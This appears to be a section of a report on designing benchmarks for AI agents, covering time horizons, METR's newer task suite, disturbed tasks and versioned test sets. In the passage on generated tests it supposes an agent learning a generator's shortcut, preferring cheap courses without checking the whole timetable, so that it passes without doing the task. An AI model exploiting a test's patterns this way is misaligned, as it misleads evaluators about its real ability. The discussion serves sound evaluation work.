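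The time a task takes humans is also an uneven scale of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

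METR has since built a newer suite and published the results on 20 November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks need human graders, which makes them harder to repeat with a dozen different disturbances.

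Long tasks may cost less to create if they are based on existing software. In MirrorCode, an April 2026 benchmark on which METR collaborated, agents rebuilt programs, including one with 16,000 lines of code. A tester can presumably check a rebuilt program against the original, but this check doesn't measure how long a person would take to rebuild it.

Disturbances make the shortage worse, because people also take longer when tools fail or requirements change. If a 10-hour task takes people 14 hours with a faulty tool, an agent's lower success rate may only reflect the longer task. To separate the effect of the fault from the effect of task length, testers would have to time people on the disturbed version too.

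### Fixed, generated and renewed tests

A fixed set of tasks lets a tester compare this year's agents with last year's, but its answers can leak into training data, and it stops distinguishing agents once most of them pass. A generator can replace leaked tasks and add slots or decoys when scores get too high.

An agent can learn the generator's patterns even when every task is new. In AgentCE-Bench, most decoys are designed to break upper limits, such as the cap on total price. An agent trained on many of these puzzles might learn to prefer cheap courses without checking the whole timetable. Testing it on new seeds would not reveal this shortcut, but testing it on puzzles with decoys that break lower limits would.

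Giving every agent its own fresh tasks would also lose the benefit of pairing. The tester should generate one set per round and use it for all agents and conditions. Checking that set may not cost much. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Claude Opus 4.7 agent checked existing benchmark tasks for about $0.60 each. At that price, checking 100 clean tasks and their 1,200 disturbed versions would cost about $780, though such checks can miss unfair tasks.

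Versioned snapshots combine the advantages of fixed and renewed sets. The tester freezes a set under a version number, uses it for a limited time, then publishes a new one and runs several agents on both. METR, for example, keeps the results of versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side. It attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Readers who saw only the latest numbers could easily mistake these changes for progress.

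If three airline agents average 70% on version 1 and 58% on version 2, a new agent that scores 64% on version 2 would probably have scored about 76% on version 1. This correction is rough because the 12-point gap may differ for stronger agents, and it fails if the original three already score close to 100% on version 1. The tester also has to run those three on both versions before their developers withdraw the models.

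For a test with disturbances, the snapshot should fix not only the tasks but also the schedule of faults, the grader, and the model that plays the customer, since a change in any of them can alter the loss. Publishing the results of every episode would let other testers add a disturbance without paying for the clean runs again, as Hugging Face suggests. But in the plan above, this would save only 500 of the 6,500 episodes, and the old runs are a valid baseline only if the agent's model and scaffold haven't changed.
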